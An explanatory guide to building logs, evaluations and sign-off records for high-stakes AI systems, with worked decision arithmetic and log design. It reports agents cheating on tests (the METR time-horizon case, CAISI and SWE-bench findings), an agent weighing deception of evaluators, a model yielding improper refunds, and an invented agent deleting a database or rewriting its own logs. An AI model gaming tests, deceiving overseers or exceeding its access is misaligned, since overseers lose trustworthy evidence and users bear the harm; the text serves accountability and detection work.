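# Which pre-deployment records to build first for a high-stakes AI system: logs, evaluations and sign-off

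## What does a team need on record before it releases a high-stakes AI system?

A high-stakes AI system is one whose failure could seriously harm people's lives, health, rights, livelihood or security. Software that sorts job applications or raises alarms on a hospital ward can be high-stakes, as can a model that runs commands inside a company's network. Before a team releases such a system, it makes records that regulators, courts, the company's own board and engineers tracing a fault can inspect later. Such a record is called an artifact.

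The three main kinds of record are logs, evaluations and sign-offs. A log is a time-stamped record, made automatically by the system, of what it received, did and returned. An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, tends to do or fails to do, with a stated scoring method. A sign-off record shows who approved a release, on what evidence, under what conditions and over what objections.

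Investigators use the log to find out what happened. Evaluations test what could happen, including in cases that nobody has met in practice yet. The sign-off record shows who accepted the risk and why. A computer security definition from NIST, the US standards agency, fits sign-off well. It describes authorization as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, to individuals and to others. The official accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

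Criminal investigators also need different records for different questions. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the artifacts that an AI system leaves behind over its life and matches them to questions an investigator might ask. Outputs, tool interactions and log files help show what the system did. Test and audit results, user feedback and version history help show when odd behaviour first appeared. Establishing accountability also requires policies, design documents and test procedures. Existing forensic methods can handle all of these records. An investigator who has only the model is much worse off, because its behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone built in a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. This classification is the researchers' judgement, but if it is right, a team that keeps no records can't count on anyone reconstructing them from the model.

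### Three example systems

Three invented systems serve as running examples.

The hiring screener scores applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones before a recruiter opens them. A software vendor builds it, and several hundred large employers use it.

The sepsis alarm reads hospital patients' vital signs and lab results and pages a nurse when it estimates a high chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A medical software company builds the alarm, and each hospital sets the score at which it goes off.

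The coding agent writes, installs and runs software on a customer's machines, with network access and the customer's passwords. It can work for hours without a person approving each step.

| System | A log might hold | An evaluation might measure | A sign-off record might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screener | The application as received, its score, the model version, the reply to the applicant | Rejection rates by sex, age and ethnic group on past applications | The executive who approved the cut-off, and the gap between groups that she accepted |
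| Sepsis alarm | Readings, risk score, time of the page, time of the nurse's response | Share of known sepsis cases caught, and false alarms per ward per day | The clinical lead's approval, the wards it covers, an objection from intensive care |
| Coding agent | Every command, file change and network request | How often the agent leaves its assigned task in a sealed copy of a network | The release decision, the tests behind it, the limits on access |

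### From model cards to safety cases

Issuing a standard record with a model is a recent practice. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page document for every released model. It would give the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data and the results, broken down by group and by combinations of groups such as age and race. They were concerned that systematic errors in commercial face recognition and other products had come to light only after the products were released and had hurt people. A model card covers evaluation fairly well, but none of its suggested headings covers who approved the release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an internal audit that runs before launch in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During artifact collection,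 the auditors work through a checklist of documents the product team should already have produced, including model cards. The test results inform a decision about the product, which may be to abandon it. The documents go into a file modelled on the design history file that medical-device makers must keep, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions. The paper illustrates the audit with made-up clients, so it gives no evidence that the audit works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a related process for outside assessors on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency. They also interviewed six experts, and they describe the positive results as early.

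AI companies have since adopted the system card, a longer report that covers both the model and the product around it, including its safeguards. The safety case, which comes from older safety-critical industries, is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For frontier models, the most capable general models of their day, one common argument has been inability, meaning that tests suggest the model could not do serious harm even if someone wanted it to. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this argument weakens as models become more capable. The developer then has to rely on safeguards and its own decision-making, and needs records of both.

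### Writing a document and instrumenting a system

Raji and colleagues warn that auditors sometimes find the documentation scattered across teams, or find none. The auditors can then make the product team write it retroactively, or write it themselves. Even an honest document written this way may mislead, because a manager who explains in October why the team chose a cut-off in March already knows how the cut-off turned out.

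The alternative is to instrument the system or process, which means building it to produce the artifact automatically instead of having someone write it up afterwards. OpenTelemetry's *Instrumentation*, from the documentation of a widely used toolkit for monitoring software, explains that a system's components must emit signals such as traces, metrics and logs while they run. Engineers can add the necessary calls to their own code, which gives them richer data, or attach a ready-made tool that needs no code changes. The second method suits a hospital that buys a sepsis alarm and cannot alter the vendor's software. Either way, the team has to set this up before the system runs, because it cannot log a run afterwards the way it can write a missing policy.

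A team can instrument its test and release tools as well as the product. A test harness, the software that runs an evaluation, can save every run with the model version and the grader's decision. A release tool can block a launch until a named person has approved it. As a small example, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a record for a single code change that lists the logs of the AI sessions behind it. The record includes each log's location and a digest, a short fingerprint that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a US government report on AI accountability, treats record-keeping within the evaluation process as the basis for end-to-end accountability.

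Software can't record why the executive found a gap between groups tolerable or what the objector feared, so a person has to write that down, preferably at the time. An automatic record is also only as reliable as its source. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, separates an agent's own account of an action from the authoritative execution record, and what the agent attempted from what took effect. If the coding agent reports that it restored a deleted file, an engineer would check that claim against the file system's log. *AI-GRACE* also calls for collecting records in proportion to their purpose, since detailed logs hold sensitive data too.

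### How sign-off rests on evaluations, and evaluations on logs

Suppose an executive who has never run the coding agent has to approve its release. She relies on a test result, for example that the agent stayed within its task in 98 of 100 runs. Ideally, she also has a threshold, which is a result fixed in advance that determines whether the release can go ahead, needs more safeguards or must stop. Her approval is only about as reliable as the test result. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a global standard, states that "Authorisation without evidence is opinion."

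A team can only tell whether the 98 means what it seems to mean by looking at individual runs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that people deciding on a release infer three things from a score: that it reflects real capability, that the capability carries over to real use, and that the system will be safe there. A pass or fail alone can't support any of these inferences. An agent may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because a tool was broken. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same mark as one that never considers it.

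Evaluators need the transcript, the full log of one run, to tell such cases apart. Kirgis and colleagues divide it into what the agent received at the start (instructions, tools and settings), what it did and got back at each step, and what it finally submitted. They also include what the grader saw, the rubric and the grading decision.

In their case study, Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. They collected runs by 13 models and looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged the transcripts, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: in nine the answer key contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the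 database or the grading. On average, agents got 20.8% of the full set right on all five attempts, compared with 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks. Both figures come to about ten tasks, so agents almost never met that standard on the flawed tasks, and the full-set score counted those failures against them. Because the search began with suspiciously low results, it was better suited to finding tasks that were unfairly hard than tasks that were unfairly easy.

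The transcripts also showed a danger that was not visible in good scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer kept pressing for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Someone approving a customer-service agent on the score alone would have had no reason to prefer either model.

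The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found several agents in one set of transcripts that often gave up on hard tasks, declaring in about 30% of their messages that the task was in effect impossible with the information provided. Two other agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. A pass rate counts all this as failure, without separating agents that stopped early from agents that couldn't do the task. That distinction is crucial when a sign-off relies on a system's inability to do something, because an agent that stops early may well succeed with better prompting or tools. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering.

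Kirgis and colleagues respond to some objections to reading transcripts. One is that better tests would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, which seems right, and more so as agents work for longer. Another is that reading thousands of long transcripts requires language models as judges, which can be wrong, and costs money that could pay for more test runs. They can only claim in reply that reading transcripts yields more per dollar than extra runs do. That is plausible for a test with half its tasks broken, but less certain for a well-checked one. They claim that a trustworthy evaluation needs transcripts, not that transcripts are enough.

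The team also needs to show that the system it ships is the one it tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors compare cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and shipped model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The auditors would also read unedited committee minutes to see whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes keeping all the evidence for a decision in a bundle that people can add to but not alter without detection, to preserve a record of what the approvers knew at the time.

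The executive's approval comes last, but she or someone else has to set the passing threshold before the tests run. Otherwise the team can choose a threshold to suit the result.

### Who reads the records, and who holds them

Technical readers, such as engineers, evaluators and incident investigators, use the evidence to find, reproduce or fix a fault. Policy readers, such as regulators, board members and compliance officers, use it to permit or regulate a system, or to hold people to account for it, without running the tests themselves. When the sepsis alarm misses a patient, the engineer wants the minute-by-minute readings and the model version, while the regulator wants to know who chose the alarm level and whether they knew how many cases it would miss. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that a single model card could serve developers, policymakers and the people a model affects. But according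 to Kim and colleagues, most approaches to evaluating AI systems still focus narrowly on technical stakeholders.

Different organisations also hold different records. The provider, such as the vendor of the hiring screener, builds the system, and the deployer, such as an employer, uses it. The EU's AI Act uses these terms and gives both parties duties over logs, but *Agentic process evidence* notes that each organisation has to work out which role it has. A company that builds the coding agent and also runs it on its own network has both roles.

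Providers usually hold the evaluations, but deployers see the system at work, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that deployers know best which failures matter in their own setting. NTIA quotes one commenter who wants deployers to record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what went wrong along the way. For example, a hospital that raises the sepsis alarm's threshold to spare its nurses false alarms is no longer running quite the system that the provider tested. Unless the hospital records that change, nobody can tell whether the provider's figure for missed cases still holds on its wards.

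## How can a team decide which record to build first?

Suppose the company behind the coding agent has two engineers free and six weeks until launch. They can't build full logging, a serious set of evaluations and a careful sign-off process by then, so the company has to choose where to start. There is a decent case for each. Nobody seems to have compared teams that built them in different orders, so any ranking has to come from reasoning, with evidence for some of the steps.

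### The case for each starting point

The best reason to start with logs is that a team can't go back and record events it missed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about deployed systems in general, with self-driving cars as its main case. Information about failures, operating conditions and the amount of use may be lost for good unless someone collects it from the start. If the hiring screener doesn't save scores and model versions, the vendor can still write a new test next month, but it can't find out what the screener did to last month's applicants. This is a strong argument, but it mainly shows that logging must be working by the first live run or pilot, not that engineers have to build it first.

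The reason to build evaluations first is that they can stop a bad release before it hurts anyone. Logs of live use can't do this because they don't exist until after release. *The ML Test Score*, a readiness checklist for machine-learning systems by Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) at Google, calls for an automated check that will either "bless" or "veto" each new model before it handles real traffic. *From More to Better* (2026) points out that a rare but damaging failure may be enough to block a launch even when average quality has improved.

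The remaining option is to start with the sign-off criteria, the thresholds and conditions that the approver sets in advance, because they determine what evidence the team needs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to specify which decisions will depend on an evaluation before they build it, because the answer affects every other design choice. For instance, an evaluation can report messy detail if a panel of experts will read it, but not if it issues an automatic verdict.

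Lin and colleagues agree, and say that teams otherwise make the mistake of starting with the data they happen to have. Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. These reports are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because they chose different vehicles, routes and test strategies, and a low disengagement rate may only mean easy roads. A hospital could make the same mistake with the sepsis alarm by counting false alarms, which is easy because its paging system stores every alarm. But the clinical lead most needs to know how many cases the alarm missed, and the paging system has no record of those because they never generate a page.

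Sign-off criteria alone don't stop anything, and a team that has never watched its system fail may pick the wrong ones. But a first draft takes only a few meetings and a page or two, so there seems little reason to put it off. Logging and evaluations take weeks of engineering, so the main decision is which of those two the engineers should build first.

### Four tests for ranking a record

Each of these arguments depends on one property of a record. Four tests, which also come from reasoning, cover the properties that seem to matter most.

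**Can the team recreate it later?** The team can't recreate a log of live use. It can usually repeat an evaluation if it keeps the model, the test set and the settings, although this may fail if an outside vendor hosts the model. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies an agent that interviews job applicants by video and runs on models with fixed version names. The paper notes that a vendor can change what it serves under the same name. Anyone can write down a sign-off threshold afterwards, but it won't prove that the team committed to it beforehand.

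**Does other evidence depend on the record?** Transcripts of test runs rank high on this criterion because a pass rate is hard to interpret without them. Breck and colleagues give an example that involves live logs. Different code often computes a model's inputs in training and in live use, and the results can differ without anyone noticing. To detect this, engineers have to log a sample of live traffic and compare the two sets of results. After interviewing 36 teams at Google, Breck and colleagues concluded that this comparison was perhaps the most important of their tests, yet it was among the least often implemented.

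A log can support other evidence only if it records the right data. Lin and colleagues stress that a crash count means little without the miles driven. Similarly, the sepsis alarm's log needs to include the number of patients monitored as well as the number of pages sent.

**Could it change the release decision?** Zhang and Esposito model a firm that evaluates an agent and then decides what to repair. If the firm can't repair anything, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the evaluation has no value and the firm loses what it paid for it. Likewise, if the coding agent will launch on the first of the month whatever the tests show, the tests can't protect anyone from that launch. Some useful evaluations also rank low on this question. *From More to Better* gives the example of a test on one kind of debugging task, which helps developers improve a coding agent. Whether a poor result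 should block release depends on how often users encounter the weakness and how serious the consequences are.

**How fast does the record go out of date?** In Zhang and Esposito's study, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews over five months. They estimate that after about five weeks, the firm's uncertainty about the agent's reliability had grown as large as the biggest difference they measured across any update. They call this figure imprecise, and it comes from a single agent whose reliability shifted in a few abrupt steps. When sampling error is small, their model puts the best interval between evaluations at √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of one round, q is the speed of drift and κ is the cost of acting on a wrong estimate, so an agent that drifts four times as fast needs evaluating twice as often.

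Giving a system more freedom can immediately make evidence out of date. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework in which tests from a stage where a person approved every action no longer count once the system acts alone. Control tests also expire after 180 days, a limit that Srivastava presents as policy, not as a finding. Different kinds of audit evidence age at different speeds, so a record that ages fast should generally either be built late or run automatically, so that the team can easily refresh it. A one-off evaluation in the first of the six weeks may be out of date by launch.

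The tests can favor different records. For the coding agent, the first test favors live logs, since nobody can recreate them, while the third favors evaluations, because they can stop the release. Deciding how much the evaluations' advantage is worth takes some arithmetic.

### Putting a number on an evaluation

Decision theorists use the expected value of information to measure whether a piece of evidence could change a decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

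Take a system that is sound with probability 0.9 and defective with probability 0.1. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Releasing a sound system gains 8 units and releasing a defective one loses 100. Releasing blind is therefore worth

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8.

Holding the system back is worth 0, so a team with no further evidence holds it.

Now give the team an evaluation that catches 80% of defective systems and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The team releases on a pass and holds on a fail. The system is sound and passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it is defective and slips through with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The plan is worth

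0.81 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.48.

Without the evaluation, the team would have held the system back and gained 0, so the evaluation is worth 4.48. Spending more than that on it would be a mistake.

A perfect evaluation would pass every sound system and no defective ones, for a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Srivastava treats this figure, the expected value of perfect information, only as an upper bound, and judges each pilot by what can be learned from that pilot. An actual evaluation can be worth much less than the upper bound. If it catches only 30% of defects, releasing after a pass is worth 6.48 − 7 = −0.52, which is worse than holding. The team would hold the system whatever the result, so the evaluation is worth nothing. With these numbers, it has to catch more than about 35% of defects before it can change the decision.

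The figure of 4.48 also assumes that the team holds the system back if it fails the evaluation. If an executive would release it anyway, the plan is worth −2.8 again. Sign-off criteria can prevent this by setting a threshold that binds the executive. Such a threshold takes very little work to set, and without it the evaluation may be worthless.

### When logs beat the evaluation

Live logs can't reveal a defect before release, but they can limit the damage afterwards. Suppose the harm builds up gradually, as it would if the hiring screener wrongly rejected a few more older applicants each week. Someone reviews the logs, notices, and stops it at a loss of 10 instead of 100. Releasing with logs alone is then worth

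0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2,

which is better than the evaluation managed. With both, the team gets 0.81 × 8 − 0.02 × 10 = 6.28. The evaluation adds only 0.08, because most of what it gains by catching defects it gives back by failing sound systems.

If the harm is one irreversible event, such as the coding agent wiping a customer's only backup, the full loss of 100 occurs before anyone opens the log. Releasing with logs is worth −2.8, the same as releasing without them, so the team holds the release and the logs add nothing to this decision. The evaluation is still worth 4.48. In Srivastava's framework, an audit done after a refund has settled likewise doesn't count as preventing the loss, though any money it recovers counts separately.

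Even when harm is gradual, the logs only help if someone reads them. Let r be the probability that a reviewer stops the harm in time. The expected loss from a defective system is then 10r + 100(1 − r), or 100 − 90r, and releasing with logs is worth

0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (100 − 90r) = −2.8 + 9r.

This is above zero once r passes about 0.31, but it beats the evaluation's 4.48 only when r exceeds about 0.81.

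| Chance that review stops the harm in time (r) | Logs alone | Evaluation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (irreversible event, or nobody reads the logs) | 0 (team holds) | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 0.31 | 0 (team holds) | 4.48 | 5.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.70 | 4.48 | 5.38 |
| 0.85 | 4.85 | 4.48 | 6.01 |
| 1 | 6.20 | 4.48 | 6.28 |

A team may believe that its r is above 0.81 because reviewers coped well in a pilot. Srivastava uses an invented refund system to show how a pilot can mislead. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, they see every case and so stop 85% of the unsafe ones. At the planned volume of 1,644 cases a day, they see little more than a third of cases and stop only 31% of the unsafe ones. The pilot's losses wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because at 300 cases a day the expected loss even without reviewers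 is $219,000 a year, which is under the company's limit of $300,000. At full volume, reviewers would have to stop about 75% of unsafe cases to keep the loss within that limit.

If r fell in the same way, logs would be more useful than the evaluation during the pilot but would add nothing to the release decision at full scale. The comparison is loose, because Srivastava's reviewers have to catch individual bad payments before they go out. Someone checking the hiring screener for bias is looking for a pattern, which a modest sample may show even when volume is high. So r could stay high for the screener, depending on whether the vendor has given anyone the job of looking and the authority to switch the screener off.

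### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is that logs help a team interpret its evaluations. The 80% catch rate, which the example treats as known, is in practice an estimate, and the test behind it may be as faulty as the airline test that Kirgis and colleagues examined. If the team believes that its evaluation catches 80% of defects when it really catches 30%, it will release on every pass and lose 0.52 on average, when it would have lost nothing by holding. Reading the transcripts might reveal the mistake. Comparing "logs" with "the evaluation" therefore undervalues logging, at least for test runs. It probably makes more sense to count those transcripts as part of the evaluation and build them together, even when the harm is irreversible and live logs can wait a little.

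The inputs are also guesses. If the chance of a defect is 5%, logs are a better first choice than the evaluation once r exceeds 0.72. If the chance is 20%, r has to exceed about 0.85. That is a modest shift, but most teams couldn't say whether their own r is 0.7 or 0.85.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of building either record and of delaying a release while engineers build it. If logging takes three days and the evaluation takes two months, logging may come first even at a lower r. The example also covers only one decision, whereas logs from this release can improve the evaluation of the next version and help a court or regulator work out what went wrong.

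A deeper problem is that expected value adds gains and losses together as if they belonged to the same person. The 8 units go mostly to the company, while the loss of 100 may fall on patients or job applicants who had no say in the release. A plan with a positive average can still treat them badly or break the law. A team can use expected value to help decide which record to build first, but not to decide whether it has any right to impose the remaining risk.

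### Two scoring methods that engineers already use

Most teams won't have the probabilities for a calculation like this, and many will use a scoring sheet instead. Two well-established methods show what can go wrong with scoring sheets. Neither was made for ranking records, but a team could adapt either.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates back to about 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). A team lists the ways a product could fail and scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A high detection score means that existing checks are unlikely to catch the failure. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and works down from the highest.

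Suppose the coding agent could destroy a customer's data. The team scores this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, so the product is 60. The agent might also leave temporary files behind, which the team scores 3, 5 and 4. That product is also 60, so both failures get the same priority even though destroying the data is much more severe.

The arithmetic fails because the scales only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying the scores can produce only 120 different numbers between 1 and 1,000, and that 24 combinations of scores produce 60.

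Shebl and colleagues also found that teams using FMEA can miss failures that occur in practice, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix. Two teams of hospital staff in England used FMEA on the prescribing, administration and monitoring of two antibiotics. Neither team listed missed doses as a possible failure, but missed doses were the most common kind of incident in the hospitals' own reporting system, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents. The numbers are small, but a hospital preparing for the sepsis alarm would do well to check its list of failures against past incident reports before scoring them.

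The car industry has since moved away from multiplying the three scores. In 2019 its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook, and AIAG (2019) announced that a method called Action Priority would replace the risk priority number. The engineer looks up the three scores in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low, with the most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6 and 2 with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both multiply to 120, but the table rates the severe failure high and the trivial one low. In his simulation of 10,000 combinations, 3,199 were high priority, while 5,141 had a product of at least 100, a cut-off that some companies use.

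But the new table doesn't separate the coding agent's two failures. In the version that Barsalou prints, the failure scored 10, 2 and 3 and the one scored 3, 5 and 4 both get low priority. A catastrophic failure gets low priority if the team believes that it is rare and that existing checks will probably catch it. That may be reasonable for a car part with years of field data, but an occurrence score of 2 for a new agent is often a guess. The detection score is just as easy to get wrong, because a log that someone reads the next morning detects the data loss but doesn't prevent it.

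Older practice required teams to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of its ratings (Quality Digest, 2020). A team building a high-stakes AI system should probably keep that rule, which fits with safety standards that require more evidence as the possible harm gets worse.

The ML Test Score uses no multiplication. Breck and colleagues list 28 tests in four sections of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The team's final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A score above 3 and up to 5 indicates testing fit for mission-critical systems.

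A team might have section totals of 6, 5, 4 and 1, with monitoring the weakest. Its average is 4, but its ML Test Score is 1 because the score is the lowest section total. Automating two more monitoring tests would raise the score to 3, while automating two more model tests would leave it at 1. A team that wants to raise its score therefore has to work on its weakest section first. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they consider all four sections important, though they acknowledge that an individual's work may not show up in the final score. They also write that implementing any test will raise the score, but the example shows that this is true only of the section total.

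A team could likewise score its logs, evaluations and sign-off separately and take the lowest score. This would reveal the problem at a company that has forty evaluations but no threshold for any of them. However, all tests count equally, which Breck and colleagues intended because priorities differ between teams, so the lowest score doesn't show which gap is dangerous. If the coding agent's live logs were slightly worse than its evaluations, a team following the score would assign both engineers to the logs, even though the worst thing the agent could do is irreversible and only the evaluations can prevent the agent's release. Breck and colleagues also drew their tests from Google's production systems, mostly ones that make predictions from streams of data, so their interpretation of the scores may not apply to agents.

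The two methods work better together. The team can start with the failures that score 9 or 10 for severity, however rare they seem, and for each one identify the weakest of the records that could prevent or limit it. For the coding agent destroying data, the problem might be that nobody has decided which test result would stop the launch. The approver can fix that this week while the engineers start on the evaluation. For the hiring screener, the problem might be that nobody is assigned to read the logs, even though the logs themselves are fine.

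## What should be logged first, and when can a log be trusted?

A team has to decide what each entry will contain, whether it starts with live logs or with transcripts of test runs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, the coding agent's log could run to millions of words without showing whose password the agent used.

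### The minimum log

Suppose a customer asks the coding agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent reads a note in the project files that describes one database as unused, and deletes it. A short log entry might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| System and configuration version | Agent 4.2; the model requested and the model that answered; instruction set 17; network access on | Which system acted, and is it the one the team tested? |
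| Input and retrieved context | "Free up disk space on server 3"; the project note calling the database "orders_old" unused | What did the agent have to go on? |
| Output | "I removed one unused database and freed 40 GB." | What did the agent report to the customer? |
| Tool call, parameters and result | 14:02:11, delete database "orders_old" on server 3; succeeded | What did the agent do, and did it take effect? |
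| Identity and authority | Session 8831, using the administrator's account, which permits deletion | Which agent acted, and with whose permission? |
| Human approval or override | The administrator approved the deletion at 14:01:50, after seeing the command but not the note | Who could have stopped it, and what did they know? |
| Later outcome | Two days later billing fails; staff restore a backup but lose six hours of orders | Did the action cause harm? |

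If the engineers saw only the output, they would learn only that the agent reported success. The full entry shows that the agent relied on an out-of-date note and that the administrator approved the deletion without seeing it. The engineers could then show approvers the reason for each deletion, which would probably help more than retraining the model.

The order of the fields is a judgment about priority, based mainly on two of the earlier tests: whether other evidence depends on the field, and whether the team can recreate the field later.

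The version comes first because every other field describes the behaviour of one particular system. It should cover the settings as well as the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been running a well-known coding test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this from the other evaluators' published transcripts, because the test's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting. *Agentic process evidence* has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model it used.

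The input comes next because it is often impossible to recover later. A web page may change an hour after the agent reads it. For agents that keep notes between sessions, the input includes those notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what investigators need after an attack on an agent. It recommends recording every read and write to the agent's memory so that investigators can detect tampering.

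The hiring screener outputs a score and makes few or no tool calls. Any damage the coding agent does comes through its tool calls, so a team that can't record both the tool calls and the final message at first should start with the tool calls.

Identity and authority are easy to neglect while only one agent is running, but if twenty agents share a login, an entry under that login can't show which of them acted. An approval logged with only a name and a time has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show what the approver saw. Someone who saw one line of a command approved much less than someone who saw the whole plan.

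Outcomes are logged last because they happen after everything else in the log. However, every entry needs an identifier from the first day so that someone can attach the outcome later. The hospital may only learn two days after a quiet night that the patient in bed 6 had sepsis, and someone then has to find that night's readings and scores.

Wang and colleagues also say a log can record the agent's reasoning, where the model writes it out. That reasoning can help explain why the agent did something, but it needs the same checking as anything else the agent reports about itself.

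### Why transcripts of test runs come early

A team can collect transcripts as early as its first test run. Transcripts have nearly the same fields as a live log, so engineers who build a system to record them have already done much of the work of building the live log.

The airline test showed that a score can be hard to interpret without transcripts. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had a more basic problem because the score itself depended on how METR treated cheating. The group estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

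An evaluator can treat a cheating run in three ways. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, four are honest successes, three are cheats and three are failures. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheats as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 57% (four out of seven) if it discards them.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice made a far bigger difference:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
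|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is more than six working weeks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide. If METR had kept only the passes and failures, it would have had the last figure but could not have calculated the others.

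An evaluator can use transcripts to separate these cases, but not to determine which treatment is right. The 11.3-hour figure also depends on how much cheating METR caught, because any cheat it missed still counts as a success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports changing no conclusions as a result.

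Transcripts are also worth keeping after the team has its score. CAISI searched evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes and found several cases of cheating. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a coding test, host logs from the systems on its leaderboard, so when someone discovered a loophole in the test, outsiders could assess how far it had affected the rankings.

Reading a few transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, someone who reads 50 transcripts has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They would have to read about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. CAISI therefore uses language models to search all the transcripts and people to check what the models flag. It started by making the models deliberately oversensitive, because it is easier to remove false alarms than to notice a kind of cheating the models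 never flag. The models worked better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also ran several models on the same transcript and, where they disagreed, checked whether a rule was unclear.

### What makes a log trustworthy

All of this assumes the log is accurate, which the team shouldn't take for granted if the system can write files and run commands. The first precaution is to write the log somewhere the system can't reach.

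Logging built into an agent's software gives engineers access to the agent's context and reasoning. Wang and colleagues contrast this with intercepting traffic at a boundary, such as by routing every tool call through a separate server. Boundary logging captures less of what led to an action, but an agent that takes over its own machine would also have to break into that server to rewrite the log. A careful team would use both methods and compare the logs.

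The log should also be tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it can tell whether someone has changed it. A common method is to chain the entries together with fingerprints:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins them, and H is the function that makes the fingerprint. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint changes and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so the team has to save the latest fingerprint somewhere else every few minutes. The intruder can still delete or alter entries made after the last saved fingerprint, but doing so to earlier entries would leave a mismatch.

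According to *Agentic process evidence*, a valid digital signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The signer may still have left out important facts or recorded false ones, and a signature doesn't prevent deletion. The design described in the paper keeps session logs out of the agent's reach, but it comes from two employees of JFrog, a vendor in this market, who report no results from using it.

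A team can check whether a log is complete by numbering the entries, so that a missing one leaves a gap, and by comparing the log with a record from another source. If the coding agent's log shows 200 network requests and the customer's firewall counted 260, the team needs to account for the other 60.

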